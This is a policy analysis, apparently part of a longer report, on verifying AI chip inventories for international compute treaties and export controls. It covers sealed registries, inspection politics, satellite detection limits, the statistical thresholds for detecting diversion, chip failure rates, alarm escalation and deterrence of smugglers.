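*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons inspectorate. It does not assume that the political will or the institutions for it exist yet. The draft agreement would create a technical body to run the inspections, under a council that at first consists only of the United States and China. Both countries would also continue to check on each other independently, so neither would have to rely entirely on the new body.

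The council's voting rules could undermine the inspections. The council approves challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site that another country finds suspicious, and it can decide to act only by consensus. Read alone, the article on the council would let either country block an inspection of its own sites.

Taiwan is another complication because it makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. It is not a party to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty either, but it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. The draft proposes a similar arrangement for chip plants.

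### Keeping declarations confidential

A full register would show how much computing power each company owns, and it could also reveal a vendor's customers and, with a little work, its prices. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever holds it. They would limit verification to computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips used for months, which would exclude most businesses.

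Governments also worry about disclosing military and intelligence data centers, whose location or size may be secret. Many of these would exceed 16 H100e. An adversary could use a list of a country's largest AI sites to choose targets. The draft agreement presents it as an advantage that consolidated chips are easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable, but a government deciding whether to sign might see this as the best reason to refuse.

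Sampling reduces how much anyone has to reveal. A country could keep its chip list private but publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, as nacicankaya proposes for TSMC, so that any later change to the list would be detectable. Inspectors would then choose entries at random, and the country would reveal only those entries and show the corresponding chips. Each entry would need a secret random number mixed in, because serial numbers follow patterns and outsiders could otherwise guess them and check their guesses.

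If inspectors opened 300 entries from a list of 100,000, they would see 0.3% of it, and about 3% after ten such visits. The list's length would still reveal roughly how many chips the country has, unless the country padded the list with blank entries. In that case, inspectors would need another way to check the total.

Sealing also prevents inspectors from comparing two lists to find a chip that appears on both, or searching a list for a serial number that turned up in a smuggling case. They could ask for a yes-or-no answer about a particular chip, but a country that had hidden the chip would truthfully answer that it was not on the list. A sealed list protects secrets well and makes declared chips easy to check, but it does little to expose a false opening inventory.

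For sensitive sites, the draft agreement allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Inspectors could also stay outside and check what passes through the gate, as they did at missile factories. But chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles, and inspectors counting chips at the gate cannot tell how many were already inside when they started.

### Whether states would admit inspectors

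The most obvious objection to an international account is that governments will not let inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring may be politically difficult because of the access it requires, and the draft agreement says that the will to adopt it does not exist today.

Supporters can point to arms control. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. These precedents show that rivals can accept inspections, but the inspections covered weapons that both sides already feared. Baker and colleagues argue that a disaster or near miss involving AI could change governments' minds quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did for nuclear weapons. That possibility is a reason to have the methods ready, although we can't predict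 from it when anyone will use them.

The draft agreement would also reward members with default approval for AI chip purchases, while countries outside it would normally be refused. This would be a strong incentive for a country such as Malaysia, which imports its chips, but a much weaker one for China, which makes some of its own and had not approved large-scale imports of the H200 even after the United States allowed them.

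Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could define refusing to admit inspectors as a violation, and that other governments could presume a country that refused was hiding something, as they do under nuclear rules. This presumption is useful only if those governments are prepared to act on it.

Fairly few governments may have to agree, too. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number whose participation is crucial. They also write that a government might accept remote location checks more readily than visits by inspectors, but that today's chips probably aren't secure enough to withstand tampering by a state. Inspections could start immediately, while remote checks might have to wait years for better hardware.

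Export controls largely avoid this problem, because BIS or a vendor can make access a condition of the sale. The host government may still object to visits by US officials, but it would probably object less to an auditor the buyer has agreed to admit under a commercial contract.

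## How small the errors must be

Even if every government admitted inspectors, the inspectors' counts would not match the records exactly, so someone would have to decide how large a gap justifies an alarm. The threshold depends on how much computing power would have to go missing to do harm and on how large the ordinary errors are.

### How much missing computing power matters

The amounts worth worrying about range from a few servers to several hundred thousand chips. The table also gives each amount in B200s, at about 2.5 H100e per B200, the rate Epoch AI's figures imply.

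| Missing computing power | Approximate number of B200s | Why the amount matters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 6 | The 2025 draft agreement would require monitoring above this size |
| 10,000 H100e | 4,000 | Satellites may miss a data center smaller than this |
| 100,000 H100e | 40,000 | A site this large would be hard to hide, but nobody can rule one out |
| 660,000 H100e | 260,000 | Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China by the end of 2025 |

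The largest amount is the most relevant to export controls. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China, which would be about a third of the country's AI computing power and about as much as the American company xAI had at the time. The estimate combines known diversions with reports from the Chinese black market, and its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. An account wrong by 10,000 H100e could still show whether smuggling on this scale was growing.

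A treaty would need much better accounts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its limit at 16 H100e partly because a cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the point at which training would require approval. The limit is also a compromise, because smaller clusters are harder for authorities to find. According to the draft, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy, but detection is uncertain at 1,000 and would likely be hard below 100. Fewer chips are needed to reach the limit if they are newer, since a single server with eight B200s has about 20 H100e.

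Other proposals would allow much larger clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten list one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues that would forbid systems faster than 10^19 operations per second, and one by Anthony Aguirre with a limit of 10^20. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so these limits equal roughly 5,000 and 50,000 H100e.

The harm a hidden site could do also depends on the treaty's limit on training. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A site with 10,000 H100e could reach the lowest limit in a little over a day, but would need more than three years to reach the highest.

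### What satellites would miss

Accounts matter more because inspectors cannot find every secret data center from above. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e. They base this on a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. In the sample they cite, it found all the sites above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

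Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100e fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

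Electricity use and heat limit how much computing power can escape notice, so that amount grows as chips become more efficient. At about 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 10 megawatts would run B200s with a combined 14,000 H100e, not counting the power needed for cooling.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to investigate individually. But they put the number at 10,000 to 30,000 for data centers above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100e. A site of that size could also pass for one of the millions of medium-sized businesses that use as much electricity.

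These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although one at the upper end would be hard to conceal. The lower figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that researchers have studied concealment too little, so the upper figure is more a judgment than a measured limit.

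Ownership records leave even more room for hidden sites. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Many of those million chips may belong to small companies that nobody has listed, but public records cannot currently rule out a very large hidden stock.

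### How accurate a total must be

Suppose an auditor compares the number of AI chips produced worldwide with the number that owners have declared or retired. Even if nobody has diverted a chip, mistakes in the records will leave a gap, which can be positive or negative. The standard error is the typical size of that gap.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the gap will exceed 1.645 standard errors only 5% of the time. An auditor who raises the alarm at that point will therefore have a 5% chance of a false alarm. A real diversion adds the number of missing chips to the gap. For the gap to pass the alarm point 95% of the time, the diversion must be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

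smallest diversion detected = 1.645 × standard error + 1.645 × standard error = 3.29 × standard error

largest acceptable standard error = diversion to detect ÷ 3.29

The next table applies this rule to the world's stock. It is a new calculation, not a standard from any of the proposals. It treats the 20.2 million chips as H100e, which fits Epoch AI's statement that 660,000 H100e was roughly 3% of the world's computing power. The last column uses a stock of 42 million, a rough figure for the end of 2026 based on Epoch AI's forecast of Nvidia's shipments.

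| Diversion to detect | Largest acceptable standard error | Share of 20.2 million H100e | Share of 42 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660,000 H100e | 201,000 H100e | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 H100e | 30,400 H100e | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| 10,000 H100e | 3,040 H100e | 0.015% | 0.007% |
| 16 H100e | 5 H100e | 0.00002% | 0.00001% |

An accuracy of 1% seems achievable if the main vendors and buyers let auditors see their records. To detect a diversion of 10,000 H100e, however, an auditor would need a standard error for the world total of no more than about 150 eight-chip B200 servers. That is unrealistic for a total drawn from thousands of companies, and the last column shows that it gets harder as the stock grows. An auditor can therefore use a world total to detect smuggling on the scale Epoch AI estimates, but probably not a single secret data center.

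### Why smaller accounts do better

The same percentage error is far less serious in a smaller account. For a buyer of 136,000 chips, the number that Megaspeed imported, a standard error of 1% is 1,360 chips. By the same rule, an auditor could detect a diversion of about 4,500 chips. A careful physical count can detect much smaller diversions, because the only errors left to resolve are mistakes in the records.

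Small accounts can also improve the total. Imagine 150 buyers of this size, who together own about 20.4 million chips, and suppose for simplicity that each chip counts as one H100e. If their errors are independent, some buyers will have counted too many chips and others too few, and much of the error will cancel out. The standard error of the total grows only with the square root of the number of buyers:

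1,360 × √150 ≈ 16,700 chips

The auditor could then detect a worldwide diversion as small as about 55,000 chips. If the whole stock had a single 1% error, the smallest detectable diversion would be more than 660,000 chips.

If all 150 buyers make the same mistake, their errors don't cancel out. A 1% error in the same direction adds up to 204,000 chips, however many accounts the auditor combines. Such systematic errors can easily happen, for example if many companies use the same faulty inventory software or a vendor gives every customer the wrong number of chips per rack.

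Converting chip counts to H100e can also introduce errors. If a registry listed 7,000 B200s as H100s, it would understate the stock by more than 10,000 H100e even if no chips were missing. A B200 conversion rate that was 2% too high would overstate the stock by about 50,000 H100e for every million B200s. Auditors can avoid both problems by balancing each chip model separately and converting to H100e only afterward.

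Dividing the world into small accounts also helps a thief who takes a few chips from many places. Suppose someone takes 100 chips from each of 100 buyers, whose accounts each have a standard error of 1,360 chips. The 10,000 missing chips would be enough for a large secret data center, but the chance of an alarm at each buyer would rise only from 5% to 5.8%. Adding the 100 accounts together would raise the chance to only about 18%. The auditor would have to match individual chips to find most such thefts.

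Baker and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which small violations of two different kinds add up to a large one. They suggest leaving a buffer, for example by setting the limit for each kind at half the amount that would be dangerous overall. This helps with two kinds of violation, but if the limit were divided among 100 buyers, each buyer's share would be too small to check using totals.

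### Chips that break or wear out

Some chips leave the stock for innocent reasons. The 0.45% yearly replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Applied to the world's stock, it gives:

20.2 million × 0.0045 ≈ 91,000 H100e a year

That is about nine times the size of the smallest site that satellites can find. The rate is too uncertain for an auditor to subtract 91,000 H100e from the book inventory each year as a normal loss. It amounts to fewer than five replacements a year in a fleet of 1,056 chips. If the true rate were twice as high, another 91,000 H100e could disappear each year for innocent reasons.

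Newer data do not settle how many chips are permanently lost, because they mostly cover failures, and a failed chip often works again after a restart. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 B200s that had 17 failures in 55 days. If every failure had destroyed one chip, the annual loss would have been 22%. But technicians could fix several types of error by resetting the chip or rebooting the server, and some failures were only drops in performance.

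Larger systems fail often too. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or nearly one per server each year. Hardware faults caused 78% of them, most often in memory. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many failures requiring vendor repair.

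Permanent losses can also be much higher than 0.45%. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a failure rate of about 30% a year, based on the 18,688 graphics chips in the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. At that rate, the world would lose 6 million H100e a year. Titan's chips were much older designs, so their failure rate is a poor forecast for an H100, but it shows how much rates can vary between systems. A dishonest owner could report the chips it had sold as failures and cite whichever published rate matched the number missing.

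Auditors should therefore ask for proof that each retired chip has been destroyed. This looks manageable for chips that break down, since 91,000 a year is about 250 a day worldwide, and owners could store them until an inspector came to certify a batch. Obsolete chips would be more work, because if companies replaced their chips after five years, they would retire about 4 million a year from a stock of 20.2 million, many of them still working. The draft agreement would also ban salvaging or reselling parts without permission, which matters because a broken server can contain working accelerators.

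Chips sent away for repair need a separate entry, since they are neither in the rack nor retired. Operators already have some of the necessary data. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) mentions that Meta tracks how often it swaps hardware in both its Nvidia and AMD systems. Auditors would also need the identifiers of the chips removed and installed.

### How soon an alarm must come

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e that was ready to run could perform 10^22 operations in about 17 minutes and finish a run banned by the draft agreement in just over a day. The next 90-day update of the chip registers would come far too late to stop it.

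A thief who has just taken the chips needs more time to transport them, install them and connect them to power and a network. This delay gives auditors a chance to notice the theft first, but only if they check often. If a treaty set its limit at 10^27 operations, the country would have to file about a dozen false registers before the same cluster reached it. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would reach even that limit in about four months.

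Slow diversion is harder to detect. Suppose a buyer with 136,000 chips sells 1,000 of them every quarter, and each quarter's records have a new, independent error with a standard error of 1,360 chips. After one quarter, the diversion is smaller than the typical error. Adding up the quarterly discrepancies helps because the number of diverted chips grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated error grows only with the square root of time. Even so, the diversion would take 20 quarters, or five years, to reach 3.29 standard errors, and the buyer would have sold 20,000 chips by then. With a standard error of 136 chips, it would pass that threshold in the first quarter.

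Frequent attestation could provide much faster warnings, but a chip that does not reply may be switched off. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of Delta, found that servers with GPUs were available 99.5% of the time. At that rate, about 500 chips in a 100,000-chip data center would not reply at any given moment for innocent reasons.

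Most of these chips would respond to a later challenge. Cui and colleagues describe one error that took a server out of service for 23 hours, so an auditor who waited two days before investigating would avoid many false alarms. A thief would get a two-day head start, but that is short compared with the wait for the next quarterly register.

### What should happen after an alarm

A 5% false alarm rate applies to every account each time someone checks it. With 150 honest buyers and quarterly checks, auditors would face about 30 false alarms a year. Suppose instead that three of the 150 are diverting enough chips for a 95% chance of detection. In a typical quarter, auditors would receive about three true alarms and seven false ones, so most of the buyers they investigated would be innocent.

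Raising the alarm point would reduce this burden. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 150 honest buyers in a quarter to 5%, auditors would have to set it at a gap of about 3.4 standard errors. The smallest diversion they could reliably detect at each buyer would then rise from 4,500 chips to about 6,900.

A cheaper solution is to check again after each alarm. If the recount also has a 5% chance of a false alarm and its errors are independent of the first count's, the 30 false alarms a year fall to one or two, but the chance of catching a real diversion falls from 95% to about 90%. The second check has to use different evidence, because an auditor who rereads the same faulty spreadsheet will find the same gap.

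Baker and colleagues propose a similar sequence for a treaty, starting with the least disruptive step:

| Step | What it could mean for chip accounts |
|---|---|
| Clarification | The owner explains the gap and supplies missing delivery or repair records |
| Focused investigation | Inspectors recount the site, check more chips and interview staff |
| More intrusive checks | Inspectors see records or rooms that they normally could not |
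| Temporary pause | The owner switches off some or all of its clusters while inspectors investigate |
| Partial penalty | Other governments impose a limited punishment even though the evidence is incomplete |

Clarification should resolve many discrepancies caused by late deliveries and typing errors. Arms control experts have recommended permanent commissions where the parties can discuss such problems before they become accusations. A recount is more expensive. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which often asks nuclear plants to recount their inventory after an ambiguous finding, describes this step as time-consuming and costly. Baker and colleagues argue that wanting to avoid this expense also gives honest owners a reason to keep careful records.

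Pauses should be rare. If 100,000 H100s rent for $2 an hour each, switching them off for a week costs about $34 million. Partial penalties are meant to deter a series of small, ambiguous violations, but they would sometimes punish a government for a clerk's mistake.

False alarms would be most dangerous under the draft agreement, which allows members to sabotage or attack another country's AI facilities as a last resort. The agreement requires credible evidence and says that measures such as sanctions should normally come first. Because so many alarms would be false, an unexplained gap in the accounts should never be enough on its own to justify sabotage or an attack.

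For export controls, the steps can be simpler. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signal delays as a continuous first check, followed by a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. BIS could also hold the buyer's next shipment until the buyer explained the gap. That would delay an honest buyer but could keep a smuggler from getting thousands more chips.

### Why imperfect checks can still deter

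Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion expensive enough, even when a determined smuggler could beat it. A rough calculation supports this for people who smuggle for profit. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and resells in China for one and a half to two times as much, giving a profit of $15,000 to $30,000. If smugglers who are caught earn nothing and pay a fine, smuggling stops being worthwhile when:

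chance of being caught × fine > chance of escaping × profit

With a 25% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $45,000 to $90,000 per chip to deter smuggling. The maximum US civil fine of twice the transaction's value would be $60,000, which may or may not be enough. With a 50% chance, the fine would have to exceed only $15,000 to $30,000, so doubling the chance of detection would let BIS deter smugglers with a third of the fine. Prison sentences would add to the deterrent, but a shell company with no assets could ignore the fine.

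Repeated checks also help. A 25% chance of detection each quarter becomes a 90% chance over two years if the checks are independent. They may not be independent, because a smuggler who has fooled an inspector with dummy servers can probably do it again. Varying the type of check between visits would make that harder.

A government that wants a secret AI project will care less about fines. It might still hesitate if exposure would end its access to foreign chips or lead its rivals to abandon the treaty. But Baker and colleagues warn that a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. Raising the detection probability for declared data centers from 95% to 99% would achieve little if a government could build a secret one with only a 20% chance of being found.

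### If AI needs fewer chips

The most serious objection to any margin of error is that the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI system keeps falling. The draft agreement estimates that it falls threefold each year. At that rate, a dangerous project that needed 10,000 H100e today would need about 370 after three years and 14 after six. To detect a diversion of 370 H100e from a stock of 20.2 million, an auditor would need a standard error of at most 112 H100e, or about 0.0006% of the stock.

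The objection rules out relying on world totals. No plausible improvement in bookkeeping could keep pace with a threefold fall in the dangerous amount each year, especially while the stock of chips grows. This fall also weakens the search for hidden sites, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be the first part of enforcement to fail.

Koopmanschap and Barten reply that tracking individual chips works whether a dangerous project needs 10,000 chips or ten, because an auditor who knows where every chip should be can notice that one is missing. They concede that stealing enough chips, for example during transport, would become easier as the number needed fell, but they see no cluster size at which the method would stop working.

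Auditing would cost more if fewer chips were enough to break the rules. Random checks that would quickly reveal 10,000 missing chips would usually overlook ten, so auditors would have to examine nearly every chip or rely on attestation. More companies and governments would also own enough chips to break the rules, and all of them would need monitoring. Exempting small owners would become riskier.

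Individual tracking also works only for chips in the registry. If the opening inventory missed 400 H100s, for example, the error might seem harmless at first, but those chips could be enough for a dangerous project three years later. Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, but warn that developers may learn to train AI on consumer cards or on many small clusters connected by slow links. A registry of AI accelerators would not cover the consumer cards.

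Baker and colleagues accept that checks probably cannot prevent violations indefinitely. They would use verification mainly to oversee the most advanced systems, so that governments could understand new abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread. Governments that needed more time could limit chip production or restrict expensive experiments with new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues call this option costly.
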